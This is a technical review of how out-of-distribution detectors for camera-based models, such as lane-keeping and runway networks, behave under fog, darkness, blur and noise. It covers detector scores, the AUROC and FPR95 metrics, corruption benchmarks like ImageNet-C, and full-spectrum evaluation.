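# How out-of-distribution detectors degrade under weather, lighting and sensor corruption

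## What detectors measure and how they are scored

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is software that runs alongside a machine-learning model and raises an alarm when the model's inputs stop resembling its training data. Engineers want these alarms most for camera-based systems. A neural network that locates lanes, pedestrians or runways returns an answer for every image, even images unlike its training data, and it often returns wrong answers with high confidence. An alarm lets the rest of the system ignore that answer or hand control back to a human.

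Weather, lighting and sensor faults make it hard to judge when a detector should raise an alarm. Fog or dusk changes nearly every pixel in an image of a road, but the image still shows a road, and a network may cope with a fair amount of either before it starts to fail. Ideally, the detector would raise the alarm at about that point. Many detectors raise it too early or not at all, partly because of the score they compute.

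*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitoring for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks that the operating conditions (weather, time of day, position) are those the designers planned for. The second, OOD detection, checks whether an input departs from the training data. The third tries to predict whether the model is about to make a mistake. The same algorithm can often do either of the last two jobs, and researchers tend to blur them, which causes much of the confusion over results in bad weather.

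### From image to alarm

The monitored model is the network whose inputs the detector checks. In the simplest case it is an image classifier. Its early layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer turns the features into one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. Some driving models output a control signal instead of a class. For example, DAVE-2, an Nvidia network used in many simulator studies, maps a camera frame directly to a steering angle.

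The detector has a function S, which gives each input x a score, and a threshold λ. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about forty detection methods on common image sets, defines the rule as raising an alarm whenever S(x) ≥ λ. Some papers flip the sign so that a high score means a normal input, but here a high score always means an abnormal one.

The threshold λ usually has to be chosen without examples of the failures to come. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) trained DAVE-2 on sunny driving in a simulator, collected detector scores from sunny laps, and fitted a gamma distribution to them. They then set λ so that only a small share of sunny scores should exceed it, trying shares from 5% down to 0.001%. That share applies only to sunny driving, so it doesn't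 determine how often the alarm goes off in light rain.

### Four families of score

The simplest scores come from the model's own output. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the maximum softmax probability, where a lower top probability means a more abnormal input. The paper also warned that this probability is misleading on its own, because networks give many of their wrong answers a high one. The energy score is computed from the logits instead, as minus the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by. It therefore keeps information about the overall size of the logits that softmax discards. In a two-class model, for example, logits of (8, 0) and (10, 2) give identical softmax probabilities, because softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits, but the energy of the second pair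 is lower by 2.

Another family of detectors measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis detector computes the average feature vector μ of each class and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features spread around those averages. For an input with features f, the score is the smallest value, over all classes, of (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ). The Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. A nearest-neighbour detector stores the training features themselves and scores an input by its distance to the closest ones. A normalizing flow is a network that learns a reversible map from the features to a standard bell curve in many dimensions, which lets it calculate the probability density at any new feature vector. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and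 colleagues, 2025) fits flows and simpler density models to features from large general-purpose image networks, so its detector needs no access to the monitored model.

Autoencoders use a different kind of score, the reconstruction error. An autoencoder compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. If it was trained only on ordinary images, it should rebuild those well and strange ones badly. SelfOracle, an autoencoder monitor that Grewal and colleagues use for comparison, compresses each driving frame into two numbers and uses the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstruction as the score. They point out as a weakness that SelfOracle shares only its training images with the network that steers the car.

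The last family of detectors measures how much several predictions for the same input disagree. A deep ensemble trains several copies of one network from different random starting weights and uses the variance of their predictions as the score. Copies of a steering network that agree on the steering angle on a sunny road, for example, may disagree in snow at night. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from a single network by repeating the prediction with a random few per cent of its neurons switched off each time. Grewal and colleagues' best configurations used 32 to 128 repetitions. Both methods take extra computing time because each frame needs many predictions.

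*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such scores are poor measures of how much an input differs from the training data. Output confidence reflects how sure the classifier is about which known class to choose, and feature distance reflects how unusual the input's features are. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs.

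### Appearance, meaning, near and far

The airplane is an example of semantic shift, in which an object or class appears that was absent from training. A sofa on the motorway is also a semantic shift for a model with no class for sofas, even in clear daylight. Fog is an example of covariate shift, in which the input looks different but the objects and their labels stay the same kind, so a pedestrian in fog is still labeled a pedestrian. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift more formally as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the distribution of labels given an input unchanged.

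Either kind of shift can be small or large. Image benchmarks usually label OOD sets "near" or "far" by how much their content differs from the training data, but the terms are not used consistently. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects as near, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far. For ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, they found no clear ordering by meaning, so they labelled the test sets that were harder for detectors as near and the easier ones as far. Far sets usually also look different from the training data. *COOkeD* (2025) describes near sets as differing only in meaning and far sets as also having a large covariate shift, which makes them easier to detect. A detector may therefore do well on a far set as much because the pictures look different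 as because their content is unfamiliar.

Driving studies grade shifts by the severity of the weather. Grewal and colleagues have an "extreme" set with night, rain, snow and fog, some of them combined, and a "moderate" set with milder rain, fog and snow and no strong changes in brightness. Keser and colleagues' tests include one collection of city street scenes under synthetic fog of increasing density. Light rain is a near shift in appearance, while an unfamiliar breed of animal is a near shift in meaning. A detector should flag the unfamiliar animal, but whether it should flag the rain depends on how the rain affects the monitored model.

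### Harmless and harmful shifts

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) uses brightness to show how hard it is to decide which images are out of distribution. A standard classifier got 93.7% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images right, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at a factor of 3 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. Guérin and colleagues see no principled place to draw the line. At extreme brightness even the correct label becomes doubtful, because a dog may be too washed out for anyone to recognise.

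With labelled images, one can check whether the monitored model's predictions are correct. A shift is harmless if the model still works under it and harmful if the model fails. The detector either flags the shift or does not, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless shift** (the model still works) | False alarm: the system discards an output it could have used | Correct |
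| **Harmful shift** (the model fails) | Correct | Miss: a wrong output goes through |

False alarms reduce availability, the system's readiness to do its job, and misses reduce safety. The table applies to only one model. A second network with other weights will fail on different images, so the same fog can be harmless for one car and harmful for another. Guérin and colleagues note that when a classifier faces a new class, the upper row, which holds correct predictions, is empty because no answer it can give is right. Covariate shift fills both rows, which makes weather much harder to score than new objects.

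Classifiers also make errors when there is no distribution shift. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that they usually get some of their own training images wrong, and it defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the image came from. A failure label records whether the model erred instead of where the input came from.

Not every study uses failure labels. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) finds that some studies count all covariate-shifted images as normal, some count them all as OOD, and some sort them individually, for instance by whether the model classified them correctly. Zhang and colleagues defend the first practice, called full-spectrum evaluation, by arguing that a blurry dog should still count as a dog. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) bases the choice on the detector's purpose. If the goal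 is to find new classes, all covariate-shifted images count as normal, but if the goal is to find failures, only those the model classifies correctly do.

A detector that flags every foggy image scores perfectly on fog if all fog counts as OOD, but under full-spectrum evaluation every one of those alarms is an error. With failure labels, its score depends on how many of the foggy images the model misread. Simulator studies use another variant. Grewal and colleagues count a miss when the detector raises no alarm in the seconds before the car leaves the track, and by their description of the metrics, they measure false alarms on laps in ordinary sunshine. If so, alarms raised while the car drives well through light fog don't add to the false-alarm count.

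### AUROC and the two meanings of FPR95

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of two summary numbers common in the literature. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen input it should flag as more abnormal than a randomly chosen input it should accept. An AUROC of 50% is equivalent to random guessing, and 100% means perfect separation. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 53.7% because the network had never needed features that separate dogs from cats. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but unhelpful to an engineer who must choose a threshold before conditions change.

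FPR95 is the error rate on one group of inputs when the threshold is set to handle 95% of the other group correctly, and papers differ on which group sets the threshold. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positive class, so their threshold catches 95% of OOD images and their FPR95 is the share of normal images that the detector wrongly flags. Keser and colleagues treat normal images as positive, so their threshold accepts 95% of normal images and their FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector misses. Lower is better under both conventions.

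A detector's FPR95 can vary widely depending on whether the 95% refers to OOD images caught or normal images accepted. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores follow a wider one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The AUROC is about 91%. Catching 95% of OOD images requires a threshold of −0.29, which also flags 61% of normal images. Accepting 95% of normal images requires a threshold of 1.645, which misses 25% of OOD images. Two papers could therefore correctly report FPR95 values of 61% and 25% for the same detector.

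### A worked example

The same arithmetic shows how a detector can raise more false alarms in mild weather. If scores on clear days again have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 1.645 gives false alarms on 5% of clear frames. Light fog that doesn't hurt the monitored model's performance might still raise the average score by 1. The threshold would then be only 0.645 standard deviations above the average foggy score, and about 26% of foggy frames would trigger false alarms, roughly five times the rate on clear days.

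Suppose that on another day a slight loss of focus smears the lane markings and makes the model fail, but raises the average score by only 0.5 standard deviations. A frame must then score 1.145 standard deviations above the new average to set off the alarm. About 13% of frames do, so the detector misses about 87% of the frames on which the model is failing.

Moving the threshold trades one problem for the other:

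| Threshold | Alarms on clear frames | Alarms in harmless fog | Misses under the harmful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 5% | 26% | 87% |
| 2.645 (5% false alarms in fog) | 0.4% | 5% | 98% |
| −1.145 (catches 95% of harmful frames) | 87% | 98% | 5% |

No threshold makes this detector work, because fog, which is harmless here, shifts its score more than the harmful change does. Its AUROC depends on which frames a study compares. It is 76% for detecting foggy frames against clear ones and 64% for detecting harmful frames against clear ones. When foggy frames count as acceptable and only harmful frames should be caught, it falls to 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

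## Why fog, darkness and noise move a detector's score

The worked example assumed that harmless fog raises a detector's score more than a harmful loss of focus does. Real scores can behave this way because they are calculated from pixels, features or logits and don't measure harm directly. Bad weather changes those quantities whether or not the monitored model still works.

### What a score estimates and what a user wants to know

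The user of a lane-keeping system wants to know whether the network is about to make a mistake. Li and colleagues instead define a detector's task as estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, and they argue that the common scores fail even at that.

The paper's main evidence on feature-based scores comes from an experiment with networks trained on ImageNet. A linear classifier was trained on their features to separate ordinary images from images of new classes, which is more help than any real detector gets. It still couldn't separate the two groups fully when the new classes resembled the old ones, because the features lacked information that no distance formula can recover. Even for the largest network, pre-trained on an internet-scale collection, the AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect.

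Output confidence was unreliable for images from both inside and outside the training distribution. Many ImageNet photographs contain several of the thousand classes at once, so networks are unsure which label to give them, although the photographs come from the training distribution. The scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. The networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, a class they had never seen, as about ordinary images.

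These experiments used new classes, and the argument changes when the shift is weather. A foggy frame clearly comes from a different distribution than sunny training frames, but knowing this is of little use to the car. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many applications are better served by a model that copes with mild covariate shift than by one that flags it. They add that engineers design networks and training routines to keep predictions stable under such shifts, so using the predictions to detect the shift works against that design.

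High confidence in fog is a problem only if the goal is to detect the fog itself. For catching errors, confidence should stay high in fog the network can handle. The right label for a pedestrian in fog is still among the known classes, so uncertainty about the label tracks the risk of error much more closely than it does for an unknown object. The objection that confidence scores measure the wrong thing is therefore weaker in bad weather than on new objects, though a network can be confidently wrong in fog too.

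Researchers disagree about whether a detector should take the monitored model into account. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) object to a 2023 proposal by Averly and Chao to flag the inputs that a particular deployed model gets wrong. They argue that every model then has its own criteria for rejecting data, which may vary widely on the same images, and that the approach is useless without a good model to start with. This seems right for a camera maker who wants to find faulty sensors, but a car needs to know which inputs its own model will get wrong.

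### What happens to the pixels

In a common physical model of fog, each pixel's value is tJ + (1 − t)A, where J is its value on a clear day, A is the brightness of the fog, and t is the fraction of light that gets through. Fog therefore multiplies the difference between two neighbouring points at the same distance by t. Since t shrinks with distance, a nearby car may keep most of its contrast while the far end of the lane disappears.

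Blur averages neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail and leaves broad shapes. Sensor noise adds fine variation unrelated to the scene. Darkness can remove detail and add noise. A sensor that collects N photons has a random error of about √N, so its signal-to-noise ratio is also about √N. With a hundredth of the light, that ratio falls to a tenth, and a camera that brightens the picture amplifies both the signal and the noise.

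### Confidence, distance, reconstruction and disagreement

Fog can lower a network's confidence without causing any errors, as an idealised example shows. Suppose a network consists only of weighted sums with no constant terms and units that replace negative numbers with zero, and that it ignores the uniform grey that fog adds. If fog halves the contrast, every logit halves too. Logits of (4, 2, 0) become (2, 1, 0), the top softmax probability drops from 87% to 67%, and the energy score rises from −4.1 to −2.4. Both changes make a detector more likely to flag the image, but the predicted class can't change because halving the logits preserves their order.

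Real networks have constant terms and layers that rescale their inputs, so the effect will be less regular. Once fog or blur hides the detail that separates two classes, the logits also stop shrinking at the same rate. The network may then assign high confidence to a wrong class, much as it does with the striped textures.

Feature-distance detectors that use the Mahalanobis score are at risk because its Σ⁻¹ gives extra weight to directions in which the training features hardly vary. For example, a feature that responds to haze might have a standard deviation of 0.1 on sunny training images and move by 0.5 in light fog. Another feature, which helps to distinguish vehicles, might have a standard deviation of 1 and move by 1.5 when an unfamiliar vehicle appears. If the features vary independently, the fog adds (0.5/0.1)² = 25 to the score and the unfamiliar vehicle adds (1.5/1)² = 2.25.

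Li and colleagues found a similar problem with new classes. When they kept only the feature directions that best separated the new images from ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC improved by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of new images made the detector worse on other sets, so choosing them required knowing in advance which kind of new images the detector would see. Weather is easier because an engineer can photograph fog in advance and see which features it changes.

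Fog can lower an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The autoencoder keeps an image's coarse layout but loses some fine detail, which accounts for most of the squared error. If fog halves the contrast, the lost detail is half as strong and the squared error falls to a quarter. Fog could also raise the error, because an autoencoder trained only on sunny frames may be unable to produce a uniform grey. Noise raises the error because it has no structure to compress, so the autoencoder can't rebuild it.

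The first effect seems to have been stronger in the tests by Viviers and colleagues. They used CIFAR-10-C, which consists of the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 artificial corruptions at five levels of severity, and counted every corrupted image as one the detector should flag. One of their detectors was a variational autoencoder, which describes each image by a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. Its score combined reconstruction quality with a penalty for unusual codes, though the paper's main results and appendix describe different measures of reconstruction quality. As Gaussian noise increased from the mildest level to the most severe, AUROC rose from 64% to 98%. Over the same range of severity, it fell from 32% to 4% under fog and from 24% to 0% under reduced contrast.

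Some reconstruction methods avoid this failure. Viviers and colleagues also tested a diffusion model, which adds noise to an image and then removes it step by step. When they started the reconstruction from step 150 of 1,000 and compared images by perceptual similarity, AUROC under fog rose from 57% to 95%. The same detector's AUROC stayed at about 50% for every level of reduced contrast, so it was responding to something in the synthetic fog other than the loss of contrast.

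Li and colleagues object on theoretical grounds to detecting out-of-distribution inputs by the disagreement between several copies of a network. They argue that more training data narrows the range of plausible parameters, so with unlimited data the copies would be identical and would agree on every input, including foggy ones. They illustrated this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that kept a probability distribution over the weights of its last layer. As they added training images, the distribution narrowed and detection got worse. I expect this argument to apply less well to whole networks trained separately, because their behaviour in fog may remain undetermined however many sunny images they are trained on.

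### Why likelihood can rise in fog

A detector built on a likelihood model, such as a normalizing flow, flags images with low probability density. Viviers and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Eric Nalisnick and colleagues as evidence that flows often give higher likelihoods to images from outside the training distribution than to images from inside it. They also cite later work that attributes this to the design of flows, which favours correlations between nearby pixels over image content.

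A simple model shows why smooth images score as more normal. It treats an image's fine detail, the part left after subtracting a blurred copy, as d independent numbers that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The log-likelihood is a constant minus Σx²/(2σ²), so it is highest for an image with no fine detail, where every x is 0. Fog that multiplies contrast by t raises the log-likelihood by d(1 − t²)/2 on average. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d is 3,072, and a modest loss of contrast (t = 0.8) adds about 553. The log-likelihoods of clear images have a standard deviation of only about 39, so in this model nearly every foggy image would look more normal than nearly every clear one.

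Noise lowers the likelihood in the same way. If its standard deviation is s times that of the original detail, the average loss is ds²/2. The effects of lower contrast and added noise cancel when t² + s² = 1. A dusk image with 80% of its contrast and noise 60% as strong as the original detail would get the same likelihood as a clear one. A real flow also models how pixels depend on each other, so the cancellation wouldn't be exact. Still, it shows that darkness needn't move the score in a consistent direction.

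Viviers and colleagues built and tested CovariateFlow, a flow that closely resembles this set-up. A filter splits the image into a blurred version and the remaining detail, and the flow learns the probability of the detail given the blurred version. They computed three scores from this model. The first is the log-likelihood, which flags images with low density. The second, which they call typicality, is the length of the gradient of the log-likelihood, meaning how steeply it changes as the pixels change. The third combines the first two by measuring how many standard deviations each lies above or below its training average and adding the two distances.

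The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10-C at the mildest and severest levels, with corrupted images as the ones to catch.

| Corruption | Log-likelihood | Typicality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 38% → 7% | 59% → 82% | 51% → 82% |
| Reduced contrast | 31% → 0.5% | 63% → 91% | 55% → 96% |
| Gaussian blur | 42% → 4% | 56% → 90% | 50% → 89% |
| Snow | 67% → 77% | 41% → 36% | 51% → 61% |
| Brightness | 57% → 79% | 46% → 32% | 51% → 68% |
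| Gaussian noise | 100% → 100% | 7% → 0.1% | 99% → 99.8% |

An alarm that looks for low likelihood would therefore go quieter as the fog thickens, while it catches even the mildest noise perfectly.

Typicality gives almost the reverse ranking. In the bell-curve model the gradient is −x/σ², so it is short for smooth images and long for noisy ones. A test that flags short gradients would catch fog and miss noise, as in the table. This suggests that much of the inversion comes from testing for deviations in only one direction. The flow assigns foggy images unusually high likelihoods, which a test for low likelihood misses.

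A combined, two-sided score fixes this but loses some sensitivity. Someone who knew that fog would be the only corruption could flip the log-likelihood and get an AUROC of 62% in mild fog and 93% in severe fog. The combined score got 51% in mild fog, which is no better than guessing, and 82% in severe fog. Averaged over all 19 corruptions, though, it reached 75%, compared with 58% for log-likelihood and 46% for typicality.

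Li and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why a better model of normal images isn't necessarily a better detector. The probability that an input x is out of distribution depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), and a likelihood model supplies only the denominator. In their example, normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD data follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the normal data flags values far from 0 on either side and reaches an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model centred on a huge negative number flags the largest values and reaches 92%, the best possible.

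Another proposed correction accounts for how simple an image is. In 2019, Joan Serrà and colleagues suggested subtracting the size of the compressed image file from the negative log-likelihood. Smooth images compress well, so this takes away less from a foggy image's score than from a detailed one's. Viviers and colleagues tested an autoencoder that combines this kind of correction with a special training method. Its AUROC under fog was 51% to 64%, above the 50% expected from guessing. Under Gaussian noise it was only 10% to 12%, presumably because noisy images compress badly and the correction takes away too much.

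Some of these results don't carry over to larger photographs. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, CovariateFlow's log-likelihood did even worse under fog, with an AUROC of 6% in the mildest fog and 0.3% in the most severe. Gaussian noise was no longer easy to detect. The AUROC was 29% for the mildest noise, so slightly noisy images tended to score as more normal than clean ones, and it reached 99% only when the noise was severe. The combined score did much better on fog (78% to 89%) but reached only 52% and 42% on the two mildest levels of noise.

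CovariateFlow also relies on Viviers and colleagues' definition of covariate shift as a change in fine detail while the coarse part of the image keeps its usual distribution. Fog and nightfall can violate this assumption because they change the coarse part too. The combined score tends to rise with severity, but they note that it rises at different rates for different corruptions, so equal scores in fog and in blur don't indicate equal damage. Their tests had no monitored model, so the results don't show which corrupted images were harmful.

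### The trade-off between robustness and detection

*The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) claims that teaching a network to recognise new objects makes it worse at handling weather, and calls this the sensitive-robust dilemma.

It arises most clearly in outlier exposure, a training method that shows the network extra images from outside its classes and rewards it for being unsure about them. The training loss on these images is the cross-entropy between the network's prediction and an even split across all K classes. It can't go below log K, which it reaches when the prediction is exactly even. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the network's loss on covariate-shifted images of known classes:

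loss on shifted images ≥ C − √2 · √(R − log K) − 2d

Here R is the detection loss on images of new classes, d measures how differently classifiers can behave on shifted images and new-class images, and C is a constant that depends on the two distributions and the set of classifiers considered.

A low R means that the network's predictions on new classes are close to an even split. If d is small, two classifiers that nearly agree on new-class images must also nearly agree on shifted ones. One of the two could be a classifier that always predicts an even split, so the trained network's predictions on shifted images must also be close to an even split. Such predictions have a high loss when there is a correct label, so the loss on foggy images of known classes goes up.

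The bound depends heavily on d, which can be as large as 1. At that value the last term subtracts 2 from the bound, and a prediction split evenly over ten classes has a loss of only 2.3. Zhang and colleagues argue that d is small because new-class images can be anything, so some will closely resemble shifted images of known classes. That is plausible for the hardest cases, such as telling an unfamiliar animal from a blurred dog, but less so when the new images are handwritten digits. Also, d compares whole distributions, so a few close pairs are not enough to make it small.

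The bound also applies to loss, not accuracy. A network that assigns 19% probability to the correct class and 9% to each of nine others has a high loss of 1.66 but still answers correctly. Accuracy can therefore hold up when a network becomes much less confident, so evidence that it falls has to come from experiments. For energy-based detectors, the paper gives a looser argument that gradient descent reduces the largest logits most during training, which tends to flatten the prediction. The analysis does not cover detectors with a separate output for novelty.

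Zhang and colleagues found that Gaussian noise clearly degraded performance on small images. They added it to CIFAR-10 test images and measured the classifier's accuracy, then how many new-class images each detector missed when its threshold accepted 95% of clean images.

| Method | Accuracy on noisy images | New-class images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, top probability | 87.4% | 42.0% |
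| Ordinary training, Mahalanobis | 87.4% | 32.5% |
| Outlier exposure, even-split predictions | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| Outlier exposure, high energy | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| Their own method | 88.0% | 5.9% |

Li and colleagues independently found the same drawback. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, then measured accuracy on two other photograph collections and on 15 corruptions, including fog, snow, frost and changes in brightness. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on the shifted images by more than 10%.

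Other results suggest that better detection doesn't have to make the classifier less accurate. The Mahalanobis detector misses fewer new-class images than the top probability does, and it doesn't affect accuracy because it leaves the classifier untouched. When Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of energy-based outlier exposure, the weakest setting cut misses from 20.6% to 14.7% while the error rate on noisy images stayed at 9.5%. Only stronger settings made the classifier clearly worse, and the strongest brought the error rate to 24.4%. On 200 ImageNet classes, outlier exposure with even-split predictions lowered accuracy by just 0.1 points, but it also improved detection much less.

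Their own method, decoupled uncertainty learning, avoids this trade-off. The network outputs a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities instead of a single list, so it can keep its average prediction at, say, 90% dog while spreading the distribution widely around it. Training increases the spread on outlier images without changing the uncertainty of the average prediction, and the detector uses the spread as its score. As the table shows, the method kept its accuracy under noise. The trade-off therefore tends to affect methods that use one quantity both to classify images and to flag unfamiliar ones.

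However, a method could keep the classifier accurate and still raise false alarms, for example by classifying a noisy image of a dog correctly but flagging it as a new object. The miss rates in the table come from thresholds set on clean images, and the accuracy column doesn't count false alarms.

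## Tests on corrupted photographs

Viviers and colleagues measured how well detectors tell corrupted photographs from clean ones, so they treated the corrupted ones as out-of-distribution. Most other researchers who test on corrupted photographs use similar images but treat them as in-distribution, because they worry that a detector meant to find new classes will react to the fog or noise instead.

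### What ImageNet-C imitates

The standard collection is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. They ran ImageNet's validation photographs through 15 artificial corruptions at five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered copies of every picture. CIFAR-10-C, which Viviers and colleagues used, applies the same recipe to smaller pictures. Only some of the 15 resemble anything that happens to an outdoor camera:

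| Cause | Corruptions in ImageNet-C |
|---|---|
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog |
| Light | Raised brightness, reduced contrast |
| Camera | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise, defocus blur, motion blur, zoom blur, frosted-glass blur |
| Stored or transmitted image | Pixelation, JPEG compression |
| None of these | Elastic distortion |

None of the 15 corruptions adds rain, and the brightness corruption only lightens pictures, so nothing in the set looks like night. The closest is shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of photons in dim light. The fog is also cruder than real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones. ImageNet doesn't record how far away each object was, so the corruption lays a patchy haze over the whole picture regardless of distance.

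Every corrupted picture in ImageNet-C has a clean version with the same content and label, so if a detector scores the two differently, the corruption caused the difference. Photographs taken in real fog don't allow this controlled comparison.

### Which side of the test the corrupted pictures go on

An idealised detector shows how much the design of a test matters. Suppose that clean pictures of known classes get scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that clean pictures of new classes average 2 with the same spread. Some corruption then adds 1.5 to every score, whatever the picture shows. Depending on which groups a researcher compares, this one detector has four different results:

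| Counted as normal | To be caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes, clean | New classes, clean | 92% |
| Known classes, clean | Known classes, corrupted | 86% |
| Known classes, corrupted | New classes, clean | 64% |
| Known classes, corrupted | New classes, corrupted | 92% |

Viviers and colleagues used the second design, which measures how strongly a score reacts to a corruption. This design favours detectors that react to even slight haze, and it does not test how well they detect new classes.

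In the third design, the detector has to rank an unfamiliar object above a corrupted familiar one. The corruption makes every comparison harder, so this design is the best test of whether a detector confuses bad weather with new content.

When both groups are equally corrupted, the effect cancels out and AUROC returns to 92%. However, a threshold of 1.645 still gives false alarms on 44% of corrupted pictures of known classes, compared with 5% of clean ones. A test of this kind can show that the scores keep their order, but not that a threshold chosen on clean pictures still works.

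Full-spectrum evaluation usually puts clean and corrupted pictures of known classes together in the normal group, so its result falls between the first and third rows. With equal numbers of each, this detector would get 78%. A larger share of clean pictures would make the damage look milder.

### Where full-spectrum evaluation came from

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed this kind of test because earlier benchmarks either left out covariate-shifted pictures or counted them as out of distribution. In their clearest demonstration, they trained a small network on MNIST, a set of scanned handwritten digits, and gave its detectors the usual task of telling those digits from letters, clothes, textures, objects and scenes. The energy score's average AUROC was above 99%. Then they added digits from house-number photographs and another set of scans,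 and counted these as normal too. The energy score's AUROC on the near sets (letters and clothes) fell to 32%, so it usually ranked the added digits as more abnormal than the letters and clothes.

They also built a score from only the means and standard deviations of the signals in the network's first layer. These numbers describe a picture's general style, such as its contrast, and contain little information about what it depicts. In the usual test, this score reached 99.8% on the near sets and almost 100% on the far ones, better than any established detector. A detector can therefore do very well on the MNIST test without distinguishing digits from letters.

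House numbers differ drastically from MNIST digits, and a network trained only on MNIST probably misreads many of them, in which case flagging them would be useful. The photographs are a more moderate test. Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and counted three sets as normal: its test pictures, CIFAR-10-C, and 10,000 ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. Against similar pictures of new classes, the AUROC was 72% for the top softmax probability, 66% for the energy score and 73% for the Mahalanobis score. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues tested the same scores with the same kind of network and nearly the same new classes, but without the shifted pictures, and got 88%, 88% and 84%.

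One of the far sets in this experiment was CIFAR-100-C, which contains corrupted pictures of new classes, so both groups included corrupted images. The top softmax probability detected the CIFAR-100-C pictures better than clean pictures of the same classes (74% against 70%), and so did the energy score (68% against 64%). The Mahalanobis score did worse on the corrupted pictures (68% against 72%). Corruption clearly doesn't add the same amount to every picture's score, the way it does in the idealised example.

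Yang and colleagues' remedy, a score called SEM, tries to remove style from the measurement. They assume that a picture's content and its style vary independently, so that the probability density of the network's final features is the product of two parts, p(x) = p(content) × p(style). They estimate p(x) from the last layer and p(style) from the first-layer statistics, and use

log p(x) − log p(style) = log p(content)

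as a measure of how normal the picture is. In fog both terms on the left should fall, leaving the difference roughly where it was. On photographs SEM reached 76% for near classes and 78% for far ones, three or four points above the best older score.

The assumption of independence is doubtful for heavy corruption, because thick fog hides content as well as changes style. SEM also discards useful evidence when style does separate the groups. In the usual digit test, it reached only 94% on the near sets, while the energy score exceeded 99%.

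### The large pool in OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet's thousand classes, using a ResNet-50 classifier. The table gives AUROC before and after they added covariate-shifted pictures to the normal group. GradNorm scores an input by the size of a gradient computed from the prediction, and SHE compares the input's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class.

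| Score | Near classes: standard | Near: full-spectrum | Far classes: standard | Far: full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 76.02% | 60.79% | 85.23% | 72.32% |
| GradNorm | 72.96% | 62.70% | 90.25% | 83.49% |
| SHE | 73.78% | 61.21% | 90.92% | 83.04% |

Most detectors lost more than 10 points on near classes. MOS lost the least, falling from 72.85% to 66.17%. It sorts the classes into broader groups before deciding whether a picture belongs to any of them. The classifier's accuracy on known classes also dropped, from 76.18% to 54.35%.

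The drop is much weaker evidence about weather than it appears, because snow, frost and fog pictures make up only about 2% of the enlarged normal group. The group contains 45,000 clean test pictures, 10,000 pictures from ImageNet-C, all 30,000 from ImageNet-R and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2. The ImageNet-C pictures are spread evenly over its 75 combinations, a fifth of which are snow, frost or fog. ImageNet-R shows ImageNet objects in forms such as paintings, cartoons, sculptures and toys, and ImageNet-V2 is a set of new photographs collected by ImageNet's original method.

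When the normal group contains several kinds of picture, its AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by size. The weather pictures can therefore account for at most 1.6 of the 15 points that the near-class result lost, even if the softmax score ranked every one of them as more abnormal than every new-class picture. All 15 corruptions together could account for at most 8 points. The remaining 7 or more must come from the artistic renditions and the resampled photographs.

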